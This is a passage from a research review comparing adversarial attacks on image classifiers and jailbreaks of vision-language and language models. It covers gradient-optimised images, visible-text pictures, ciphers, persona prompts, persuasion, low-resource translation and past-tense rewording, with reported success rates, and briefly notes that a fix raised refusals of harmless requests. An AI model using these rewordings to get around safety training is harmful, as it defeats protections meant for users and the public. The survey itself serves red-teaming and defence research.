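The gradient search was also weak in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019). One CIFAR-10 model, trained on rotated and shifted pictures, scored 91.83% with no attack, 89.87% under the gradient search and 69.74% under the grid. Testing it only with gradients would have made it seem almost immune. Gradients were still useful in training. Using them to choose the training pictures gave 78.89% accuracy under the grid, slightly above the 77.34% from choosing the worst of ten random settings.

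An attacker with the weights can also run the grid search, so the experiments show only that the gradient added little to what random tries already achieved.

### Poor local maxima and a cheap grid

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the failure of gradient search to the shape of the loss. For a few pictures, they plotted the loss against the angle and a sideways shift, and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if the classifier still labels the picture correctly. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. They also marked which angles fooled the ImageNet classifier for 50 pictures. These angles formed scattered patches, so a picture might be misclassified at one angle, classified correctly a little further on, and then misclassified again.

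Earlier researchers had found that gradient searches inside the pixel ball tend to reach peaks of similar height from different starting points, so it matters little which peak the attacker reaches. Rotations and shifts plausibly differ because the attacker can change only three numbers, which leaves few ways around a dip, whereas a search over 150,528 pixel values can nearly always find some way to keep going up.

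With only three numbers to choose, an attacker can also search nearly the whole range. Each added number multiplies the size of the grid. Ten numbers with ten values each would require ten billion queries, and trying five settings for every pixel value in an ImageNet picture would require a number of queries with more than 105,000 digits. With three numbers, 775 queries cover the range fairly well. When Yang and colleagues tried a finer grid of 7,500 settings on three CIFAR-10 models trained to resist rotation, accuracy fell by only another 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

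The gradient would help little here even if the loss were perfectly smooth. Its √d advantage from the linear example, which was 388 for an ImageNet picture, falls to about 1.7 for three numbers with equal effects. An attacker who guesses the three signs at random gets them all right one time in eight, and can estimate the whole gradient with six queries.

The attacker in this experiment can only rotate and shift the image within fixed bounds, so in one sense they have far less choice than an attacker who can change each pixel independently by a small amount. The result shows what happens when a few numbers that move the whole image replace many small independent changes, but we can't infer from it what happens when an attacker can submit anything.

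### The chance that repeated tries succeed

Ten tries can do so much because failures are common. Let p be the failure density for one picture, meaning the fraction of allowed settings that make the classifier wrong. A random setting fails to fool it with probability 1 − p. If the attacker draws k settings independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

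1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance that every try fails is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the attack succeeds about 89% of the time. With p = 0.01, ten tries succeed only about 10% of the time, and the attacker needs about 230 tries for a 90% chance of success.

The attacker chooses each of these tries independently of earlier results and only needs to see the classifier's top label. Hiding or scrambling the scores therefore would not protect a classifier from this attack, though it makes query attacks inside the pixel ball much harder.

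The formula applies to one picture at a time. When p varies between pictures, the overall success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ across pictures, which is lower than the formula gives for the average p. Suppose half the pictures have p = 0.4 and the other half can't be broken at all. The average p is still 0.2, but ten tries now succeed on about 50% of pictures instead of 89%, because extra tries add little on pictures that already break easily and nothing on pictures that never break.

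The accuracies in the table imply that the failure density p varies a great deal from picture to picture. If we assume that pictures the model gets wrong from the start stay wrong, one random setting broke about 34% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures and 17% of the ImageNet ones. If every picture had the same p, ten tries would leave accuracies of about 1.4% and 12%, but the actual figures were 20.13% and 47.83%.

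The model classified 31.42% of the ImageNet pictures correctly at all 775 grid settings, so their failure density is probably zero or close to it. If all the remaining pictures shared one value of p, ten tries would leave an accuracy of about 33%, well below the 47.83% that Engstrom and colleagues measured. Many of the breakable pictures must therefore break at only a few settings. This agrees with their own count, in which most pictures failed at a small share of grid points, while a significant minority failed at 20% or more. Random tries quickly find a failure for pictures in that minority, but the grid is needed for those that fail at few points.

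### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Failures were even more common when researchers turned the object itself. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception v3 on 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus, a park bench and a traffic light. A renderer, a program that turns a 3D scene into a picture, showed each object in different poses. Six numbers set the pose, three for position and three for rotation, and the object could turn all the way round. The classifier got 83% of ordinary views right. On random poses, with three million pictures per object, the median accuracy across objects was 3.09%.

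That figure includes every pose with the object's centre inside the frame, whether or not a person could name the object. Correct answers were concentrated among poses close to the camera, so some of the errors may come from objects too small to recognise. Failure density also varied widely by object, from 99.7% for a jeep to 50% for an umbrella and 4% or 5% for three footballs, which look much the same from every side. Even at the umbrella's 50%, ten random poses would almost certainly include an error.

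Alcorn and colleagues also reported that 99.9% of a sample of confident errors carried over to AlexNet, an older classifier. That is barely higher than the roughly 99.7% of random poses that AlexNet got wrong, so an attacker wouldn't need a substitute model to find poses that fool it.

To compare search methods, they set the harder goal of making the classifier give one particular wrong label. All three methods started from the best of 300 random poses and then ran for 100 rounds.

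| Method | Median share of trials that reached the target label |
|---|---|
| Random search | 78% |
| Gradients estimated from small changes to the pose | 92% |
| Gradients computed through a renderer | 32% |

An ordinary renderer has no useful gradient, because a pixel at the edge of a bus switches abruptly from background to bus. The third method used a renderer that smooths these switches. Its gradients were noisy, and its lighting and picture quality differed from the ordinary renderer's, so Alcorn and colleagues warn that the method's 32% is not directly comparable with the other results.

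The estimated gradients helped and required no access to the weights, but they used more queries. The gradient search described the pose with nine numbers and nudged each one up and down, which took 18 pictures per round, or about 1,800 in all, while random search drew one new pose per round. But the choice of targets favoured random search, because they were the wrong labels it had already found most often for each object. The experiment suggests that gradient estimates are useful when the attacker wants a rare outcome, as gradients were for targeted attacks inside the pixel ball. It doesn't show that random search would still lose with an equal number of queries.

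The 97% figure describes older networks. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on very large collections of pictures, including one trained on 300 million pictures and another on 3.6 billion, are quite robust to unusual poses. The network trained on 300 million, a version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5% of random rotations in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). This test was easier than the 2018 one because the object's position didn't vary. Failure density again differed between objects, and EfficientNet was right in all 180 tested poses for six of the 51 objects.

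They also asked people and several 2024 models to choose between two labels for each rotated object. People with unlimited time chose correctly in 98.9% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 97.7%, while the best of five pure image classifiers did so in 70.1%. Nearly half of the rotated pictures had fooled EfficientNet, so the test was harder than one using a random sample.

In a more recent test, on models that control robots, failures were less common and a guided search beat random trials. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take in camera images and an instruction and output a robot arm's movements. In simulation, one of the strongest, π0.5, failed 4% of its tasks under normal conditions and 35% when objects were randomly rotated. A search over three rotation angles, which used no gradients, raised the failure rate to 86%. In each of 50 rounds, the search drew ten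 settings from a distribution of candidates, then shifted and reshaped the distribution towards the most damaging ones.

The search looks for a region of bad poses rather than a single pose, so more of the poses the attacker samples from it cause failures. On one group of tasks, poses from the final cloud made π0.5 fail 98% of the time. When Liu and colleagues made the cloud ten times as wide, the rate fell to 18%, the same as for random poses. When the search varied the lighting, failures rose only from 5% to 12%. Rotating objects may also cause some failures by making the task itself harder, since a cup on its side is harder to pick up as well as to recognise.

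### Searching inside an image generator

Rotation and pose involve only a few numbers, so they can't show whether random tries remain competitive when an attacker can make many kinds of meaningful changes. Image generators can be used to test this. A diffusion model produces a picture by removing noise in steps from a latent, a compressed description of the picture that still contains thousands of numbers. Changing the latent can alter shapes and textures while the generator keeps the result looking like a photograph.

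In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) moved six query attacks from pixels to latents. They ran each image partway back towards noise, then let the attack adjust the latent during the last five steps of rebuilding the image. The attacks used only the classifier's scores. Average accuracy across eleven ImageNet classifiers was 89.4% before the attacks. The table shows average accuracy after up to 720 queries per image.

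| Query attack on the latent | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD, which estimates the gradient from random patterns | 12.1% |
| NES, which also estimates the gradient | 12.6% |
| Square Attack | 24.1% |
| SimBA, which tries changes to one number at a time | 70.8% |

With thousands of numbers to adjust, gradients were useful again. The two attacks that estimate them did best, and changing one number at a time was far too slow. Square Attack had needed fewer queries than NES inside the pixel ball, but here it did worse than NES, probably because its squares suit the way image networks process neighbouring pixels, which helps less in a latent.

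The attacker still didn't need the classifier's weights. The strongest attack using gradients from substitute models left the classifier with 17.7% accuracy, while ZOsignSGD left it with 12.1%. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack using the classifier's own gradients, so their comparison cannot show how many queries the weights would have saved.

These attacks are bounded too, as each adjustment could change any number in the latent by at most 0.1, but no limit applied to the final pixels. The researchers judged the pictures by FID, which compares the overall statistics of a set of pictures with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. The ZOsignSGD pictures scored 59.6, close to the 57.8 of the untouched photographs. A good score shows that the set looks natural as a whole, but it can't confirm that each picture still shows its original object. The same labelling problem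 led image researchers to adopt the pixel ball.

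## Image and text attacks on the same multimodal model

Vision-language models accept both images and text and answer in text, so researchers can attack the same model through a continuous input or a discrete one. In 2023, images optimised with gradients made these models produce harmful text on every attempt, while text optimisers succeeded on fewer than one attempt in ten. Neither attack had to be hidden, so the freedom to submit any input can't be the only reason gradients are less useful in text. Most of the evidence points to the discreteness of tokens instead. Freedom still matters, though, because it lets attackers skip gradients and submit an image of the written request.

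### How pictures and words reach the language model

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical vision-language model as having three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors. A connector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's text and writes an answer.

The language model has a table with one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it replaces every token in a text prompt with that token's embedding. The vectors that come from an image don't have to match any entry in the table.

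Every step from the pixels to the answer is a smooth calculation. An attacker with the weights can compute how the probability of a chosen answer changes with each pixel value, and can then run PGD just as on a classifier. In text, the gradient reaches the embedding at each position, but the attacker can only swap whole tokens. If g is the gradient of the loss at one position, the predicted effect of replacing token a with token b is

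g · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. Because this prediction is often wrong for a whole token, many text optimisers use it only to pick out promising replacements and then run the model on each one to see what it really does.

### Text optimisers and image attacks in 2023

Carlini and colleagues tested both image and text attacks in their 2023 paper. The attacker wanted the model to produce a given toxic phrase, one to three tokens long, after a harmless conversation. The text attacker had access to the model's weights and could insert up to 30 tokens, which didn't need to make sense. In the easier version of the task, these tokens came after the user's question, close to the start of the answer.

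The main target was Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic output. ARCA, an optimiser that changes one token at a time, succeeded on 8% of attempts, and GBDA, which optimises token probabilities at each position, succeeded on 1%. On LLaMA, the model Vicuna was built from, ARCA succeeded on 61% of attempts.

Vicuna's training might have removed nearly all the prompts that work, or the optimisers might have been too weak to find them. To see whether the second explanation was plausible, Carlini and colleagues built a test in which a solution always existed. They used GPT-2, an older and smaller model with no safety training, because brute force was practical on it. They took fragments of text that almost always lead to the same next token, such as a first name that nearly always precedes one surname. They then put a huge number of contexts in front of each fragment and looked for a token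 that the model produced with a probability of only about one in a million. The optimisers had to find any context that led to that token.

ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The tests were hard, since trying contexts blindly would take about a million attempts on average. But without the extra tokens, ARCA failed almost nine in ten tests that brute force had already solved, so its 8% on Vicuna is poor evidence that few successful prompts exist. Stronger text optimisers soon followed, including the suffix attack GCG.

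The image attacker started from random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps, with no effective limit on how much the image could change. The attack succeeded every time on every model.

| Model | Attack success rate | Average ℓ2 distance from the starting picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned version | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, version trained on human feedback | 100% | 2.71 |
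| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 2.51 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture changes each value by less than two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker was free to change the picture completely, but the gradient-based search found a successful one very close to the starting picture. MiniGPT-4 also contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the same language model that had resisted the text optimisers failed every time when attacked through a picture.

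### What lifting the limit on pixel changes added

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, ran the same attack under several limits and then under none. Each attack optimised a single picture to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. The limited attacks started from a photograph of a panda and the unlimited one from noise. They paired each picture with 40 harmful requests, many for content quite different from those sentences, and judged the answers by hand. The last column of the table is the average of the other four.

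| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 36% |
| Picture, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 63% |
| Picture, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 76% |
| Picture, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 74% |
| Picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 79% |
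| Optimised text, no limit | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 45% |

The tightest limit, 16/255, allowed most of the gain. Loosening it to 32/255 added about 14 percentage points, and removing it added only three more. In two of the four categories, the 32/255 image did better than the unlimited one. On a separate test with 1,225 prompts, an automatic classifier flagged 67.2% of answers as toxic with the 64/255 image and 66.0% with the unlimited one.

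An unlimited attacker can submit any picture that a limited one can, so these reversals must come from the search. PGD lowered the loss on 66 sentences, and that loss is only a rough guide to how the model will answer other requests. Raising the limit beyond a fairly small size therefore helped this attacker little. PGD behaved much the same way on undefended ImageNet classifiers, where its success rate barely changed with the size of the limit.

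The text attacker in the last row had as much freedom as the unlimited image attacker. In MiniGPT-4 a picture takes up as many positions as 32 tokens, so Qi and colleagues let the text attack use any 32 tokens. They kept the same loss and ran the same 5,000 iterations, which took about twelve times as much computation for text. Even so, the text attack reduced the loss less than the most tightly limited picture did, and it made the model less likely to comply with requests about violence than the ordinary panda picture did. On the toxicity test, however, it scored 54.8%, slightly above the 53.6% of the 16/255 picture. Qi and colleagues caution that better text optimisers might narrow the gap.

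Gradients didn't lose value on pictures once the limit was gone, which suggests that the missing limit isn't what made them less valuable on text. But pictures and text differ in more than discreteness. A picture has many more values to adjust than a prompt of 32 tokens, and developers had trained these models to refuse harmful requests in text rather than in pictures. Experiments that change the discreteness itself provide better evidence.

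### Continuous text and discrete pictures

An attacker who runs a text-only model on their own computer can skip the embedding table and feed the model any vectors they like. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) used gradients to optimise such vectors on four open models, and its attacks overcame safety training orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) optimises the vectors of the tokens already in the prompt, so the visible wording stays the same. The input still enters as text would, without an image encoder, so the speed must come largely from removing the restriction to real tokens. Attackers can't do this through an ordinary chat service, which accepts only tokens.

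Some models convert pictures into discrete tokens instead. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon, which converts each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list. The conversion rounds each part of the picture to the nearest entry, and rounding has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore trained a small network to imitate the conversion smoothly and computed gradients through it. They tested the resulting pictures on 80 harmful requests and compared them with GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist token replacements.

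While the smooth substitute kept the image input continuous, the pictures worked on 71.3% of requests, compared with 63.8% for GCG, the text attack, and took less than half as much computation. When the researchers restored the real conversion, which makes the image input discrete like the text, the same pictures worked on only 47.5%, below GCG's rate. Pictures optimised with a different substitute dropped from 70.0% to zero.

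### Requests carried by writing and scenes

Image attackers don't need gradients if they put meaning into the picture. Gong and colleagues' attack displays the harmful request as ordinary visible writing in the image and adds a harmless-looking text prompt that asks the model to respond to what it sees. It needs no optimisation and no access to the model's weights or scores. In 2023 it succeeded on an average of 82.5% of 500 questions across six open models. The researchers attribute this to training that taught the models to connect the meaning of pictures with the meaning of words but did not extend their refusals to requests that arrive as pictures. The attack in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) also relies on a model's ability to read text in pictures and requires no knowledge of its weights.

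This is semantic search through the image input, and it weakens any claim that continuous inputs make gradients necessary. The attacker's freedom matters here because clearly legible writing doesn't fit within a small perturbation of a panda photograph, whereas gradient attacks do well under that limit. Lifting the limit added little to the gradient attack but made it possible to attack with legible text.

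Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested whether such attacks work better in pictures than in text. One attack, a cipher, replaces the words of a request with symbols and supplies a key in a second picture. Another replaces a harmful object in a scene with a harmless one, such as a banana, so that the surroundings imply the original object. Each attack has a text version, which uses nonsense words instead of symbols or sentences instead of pictured scenes. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one of five attempts succeeded, as judged by three language models.

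| Model | Cipher in text | Cipher in pictures | Replaced word in text | Replaced object in a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 16.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 39.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 29.5% | 35.6% |

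Pictures had a large advantage over text in only two of the twelve comparisons, the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the scene on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another attack, where the model had to work out a forbidden concept from a set of analogies, the text version succeeded more often on all five models tested with both versions, partly because models misunderstood the pictures more often. So image input doesn't reliably make a semantic attack stronger. The differences between models are much larger than those between pictures and text.

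Plain writing is also much less effective against newer models. When Azulay and colleagues reran the 2023 attack on these six, it succeeded on 3.8% to 49.1% of requests, averaging about 22%. They used a different set of requests, so the fall from 82.5% doesn't measure the improvement exactly.

### Optimised pictures that fail on other models

Gradients are much less useful when the attacker has to compute them on a model other than the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. A picture optimised against one model always jailbroke that model, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or language model. A picture optimised against eight models at once took about as many steps as one optimised against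 a single model. It jailbroke all eight, but no model outside the group.

The attack did transfer to some extent between near copies. When two models started from identical weights and one was trained on extra data, an attack optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An attacker who optimised against eight close relatives of the target could usually reach nearly the full effect, but few attackers will have that many for a commercial model.

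Qi and colleagues had reported that their images did transfer between models. One optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's share of toxic answers from 34.2% to 57.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that result but don't count it as a full jailbreak, because they required answers to be both harmful and useful to the person asking.

The failure is surprising because gradient attacks often transfer between ordinary image classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that starts with two networks that always give the same output but represent their inputs differently. Suppose one computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for input x, and the other uses a rotated version of that vector. Any change to x affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the first output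 changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation between the two representations. For the strongest δ and a random rotation, the fraction of the effect that transfers averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√H, where H is the number of entries in the vector. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.6%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a vision-language model much like a vector added inside it, because each model's connector translates pictures in its own way. Pixels are not strictly internal, but two of their experiments support the role of the connector. When they bypassed the connector and optimised the vectors it normally passes to the language model, the attack did transfer. They also used GCG to optimise text against pairs of models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, and tried the result on 14 others. The same text could succeed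 on every request with some models and on none with others. Tokens are harder to optimise than pixels, but all these models learned the meanings of tokens from similar text.

More recent work has made pictures transfer better between models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) shifted, rotated and resized the picture at random during optimisation, penalised grainy noise, and rewarded answers for having the right meaning rather than one exact wording. They computed gradients only on Qwen2-VL and tested the picture on five other open models. The test used 315 of Gong and colleagues' questions and left out those asking for legal, financial and health advice, which models may reasonably give.

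| Input | Average success on the five unseen models |
|---|---|
| No attack | 41% |
| Qi and colleagues' gradient attack | 41% |
| Gong and colleagues' visible writing | 67% |
| Cui and colleagues' gradient attack | 71% |

The older gradient attack did no better than asking directly. The new one only slightly outperformed visible writing, which takes no optimisation but needs a new picture for each request, whereas the new attack uses the same picture for every request. Part of the new attack's success might have come from the accompanying text prompt, which pushes the model to comply. On four of the unseen models, success averaged 41% with that prompt alone and 72% with the picture added. On three small commercial models, the attack reached 32%, compared with 20% for direct requests.

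The random shifts and rotations also made shapes resembling letters appear in the optimised pictures. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer between models because so many models learn to read text in pictures. If they are right, using gradients to find pictures that work across models leads partly towards the kind of picture a person could make by hand.

### Pixel attacks that estimate the gradient

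An attacker without the weights can also estimate gradients from the target's outputs. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called ZO-SPSA, which works like the NES attack on classifiers but uses a single random pattern for each step instead of averaging over many. With no limit on changes to the image, it succeeded on 83.0% of test requests on InstructBLIP, 73.0% on LLaVA and 60.0% on MiniGPT-4.

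The true gradient mainly saved time. Guan and colleagues ran 50,000 iterations where Qi and colleagues' attack needed 5,000.

| Model | Hours with true gradients | Hours with ZO-SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9 | 55 |
| LLaVA | 6 | 48 |
| InstructBLIP | 3 | 22 |

ZO-SPSA used less memory than the gradient attack, and only half as much on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. With no limit on changes to the image, its success rates on MiniGPT-4 were within four percentage points of the gradient attack's in all four of Qi and colleagues' categories. The gap was wider on the toxicity test, where 54.1% of answers were toxic, compared with 66.0% for the gradient attack.

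The attack is black-box only in a loose sense, because computing the loss requires the probability that the model gives to chosen harmful sentences, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't reveal. Noheria and Yao (2026), in *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning*, instead adjust image noise in response to the model's feedback, but they also reword the text prompt.

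ZO-SPSA's progress was also erratic. In a trial on MiniGPT-4 with fainter patterns, 54.0% of answers were toxic after 10,000 iterations but only 36.0% after 30,000, close to the 34.8% for an ordinary picture. In the transfer tests, between 61% and 62% of LLaVA's answers were toxic whether the researchers had optimised the picture on LLaVA itself or on either of the other two models. If the attack depended on details of the target, the picture optimised on LLaVA should have worked best. Heavy noise of any kind may make LLaVA's answers more toxic, and a comparison with random noise of the same strength would show how much the optimisation added.

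## Role-play, persuasion and translation applied without feedback

An attacker can choose a type of rewording in advance, apply it to every request and ignore the model's replies. In 2023 and 2024, single attempts of this kind got OpenAI's leading models to give on-topic answers to between half and three quarters of requests that they almost always refused when worded plainly. The attacker needed no gradients or search. Results on newer models are mixed. One model from 2026 resists role-play but often yields to persuasion. Many of the answers counted as successes were of little use to the attacker.

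### Why safety training misses reworded requests

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for these failures. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. If the prompt includes a harmless-looking instruction that rules out a refusal, the model must violate either that instruction or its safety training. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a huge and varied collection of text, but its safety training uses far fewer examples, so the model understands some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse.

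Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They collected one answer per prompt and labelled the answers by hand. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an eager phrase of agreement worked on 7 requests, while telling it to begin with a plain greeting worked on 2. Rules that banned the usual wording of a refusal worked on 8, and reversing those rules worked on none. Only the content of the instruction differed within each pair, so these results support competing objectives as an explanation.

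To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues encoded the requests in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. This worked on 11 requests with GPT-4 and 12 with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo usually gave an unclear answer because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, but its safety training didn't cover that ability. The researchers argue that making models larger will not by itself close such gaps.

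This evidence is indirect, since the researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained the models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for specific failures are not sufficiently understood. The causes also overlap. Developers can add examples of conflicting instructions to the safety training, so whether an attack that uses such a conflict succeeds also depends partly on what the training covers.

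### Persona prompts

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a character who has no rules. It mainly exploits competing objectives, because it gives detailed instructions for playing the character and often fixes how the answer must begin. Wei and colleagues tested one that was popular on a jailbreak-sharing website. With one attempt per request, it worked on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and none with Claude v1.3. On another 317 requests, which the researchers did not look at until they had collected the data, it worked 86% of the time with GPT-4 and never with Claude.

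The role-play attacks never worked on Claude, probably because of specific training. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had taught it to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless request inside these prompts. But for each of the 32 requests tested, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude. Most of those attacks were not role-play, so the 100% success rate reflects the variety of rewordings available rather than the strength of personas.

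### Persuasion

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical argument, appeals to authority and misrepresentation. Most of these give the model a reason to help, which again puts helpfulness in conflict with safety. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes jailbreaks that state a purpose, such as education or research, to the same conflict.

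The researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite requests using a named technique. They produced 20 rewrites for each combination of 42 requests and 40 techniques, 33,600 in total, and sent them to the ordinary GPT-3.5. That model refused all the requests in their plain form. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked more than 60% of the time in some of the 14 categories of harm, while threats did poorly.

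A second experiment used 50 requests and more target models. For each request, the attack tried the techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until GPT-4, acting as judge, gave an answer the highest possible harm score. One trial is a pass through all 40 techniques, so three trials allow up to 120 attempts. Within three trials, the attack succeeded on 68% of requests with Llama-2 7B, 86% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. Within ten trials, or up to 400 attempts, the rates were 92%, 94% and 92%, respectively. The attack never succeeded on Claude 1 or Claude 2 within three trials.

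These rates are compatible with a low chance of success on any one attempt. If every attempt on GPT-4 had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 88% of requests would be broken within 120 attempts and more than 99% within 400. The actual figure at 400 attempts was 92%, so some requests must have been much harder to break than others.

The attack did not adapt to the target's replies, but for this experiment Zeng and colleagues had retrained its rewriter on 230 rewrites that had already worked on GPT-3.5. The results for GPT-4 and Llama-2 are therefore better evidence than those for GPT-3.5 of what prepared rewrites can do against an unfamiliar model. On Llama-2, the gradient-based suffix attack GCG reached a success rate of only 16% in three trials, even though it used the model's own weights. The two attacks' budgets are hard to compare because each GCG trial includes many optimisation steps.

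Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, since GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. After three trials, however, the gap between 88% and 86% is one request out of 50.

### Translation

Translation exploits mismatched generalisation. A model may have learned a language from its general training without being trained on refusals in it. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent each version to GPT-4 once, and translated the answers back into English. They labelled the results by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success. The table shows English and the four languages with the least available training data.

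| Language | On-topic answer | Refusal | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 refused fewer than one in twenty of the Hmong requests, but it usually didn't answer them either. Instead, it often identified the language or translated the request. The attack therefore works best in a language that the model handles well enough to give an answer but that its safety training largely leaves out.

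At least one of the four languages worked on 79% of requests, compared with 53% for Zulu alone, so an attacker gains a lot by trying several. If successes in different languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%, so they overlapped only slightly more than chance would produce. The combined rate was only 22% for four languages with moderate amounts of training data and 11% for four widely used languages.

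### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording a request as a question about how people did something in the past, a much smaller change than translation, was often enough to get past GPT-4o's refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 requests. With GPT-4 as judge, a single attempt succeeded for 57% of them, compared with 1% for the original wording. At least one of 20 attempts succeeded for 88%.

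If every request had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed on practically all of them. All 20 attempts failed on twelve requests, so the chance of success again varied widely between requests. The attack worked best on hacking and fraud. It worked less well on harassment and disinformation, perhaps because those requests contain more obvious warning words.

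The choice of judge made a large difference. The table shows success within 20 attempts under two of the judges.

| Model | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 65% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 25% |
| Llama-3 8B | 27% | 9% |
| R2D2 | 98% | 56% |

R2D2's developers trained it specifically to resist GCG, a gradient attack, but this protection did not extend to requests rewritten in the past tense. However, the model was weak to begin with, and answered 23% of the plain requests according to GPT-4. According to the Llama-3 judge, GCG suffixes optimised on another model succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 65% for the past tense.

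Future-tense rewrites also worked, though less well. With GPT-4 as judge, they succeeded on 61% of requests with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as less harmful.

They also tried to close the gap by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals, then testing it on 50 other requests. When these examples made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero. This is good evidence for mismatched generalisation, because adding the missing kind of input fixed the problem. But the model's refusals of harmless requests on similar topics also rose, from 3% to 6% with the smaller share and to 22% with the larger one.

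### Models from 2025 and 2026

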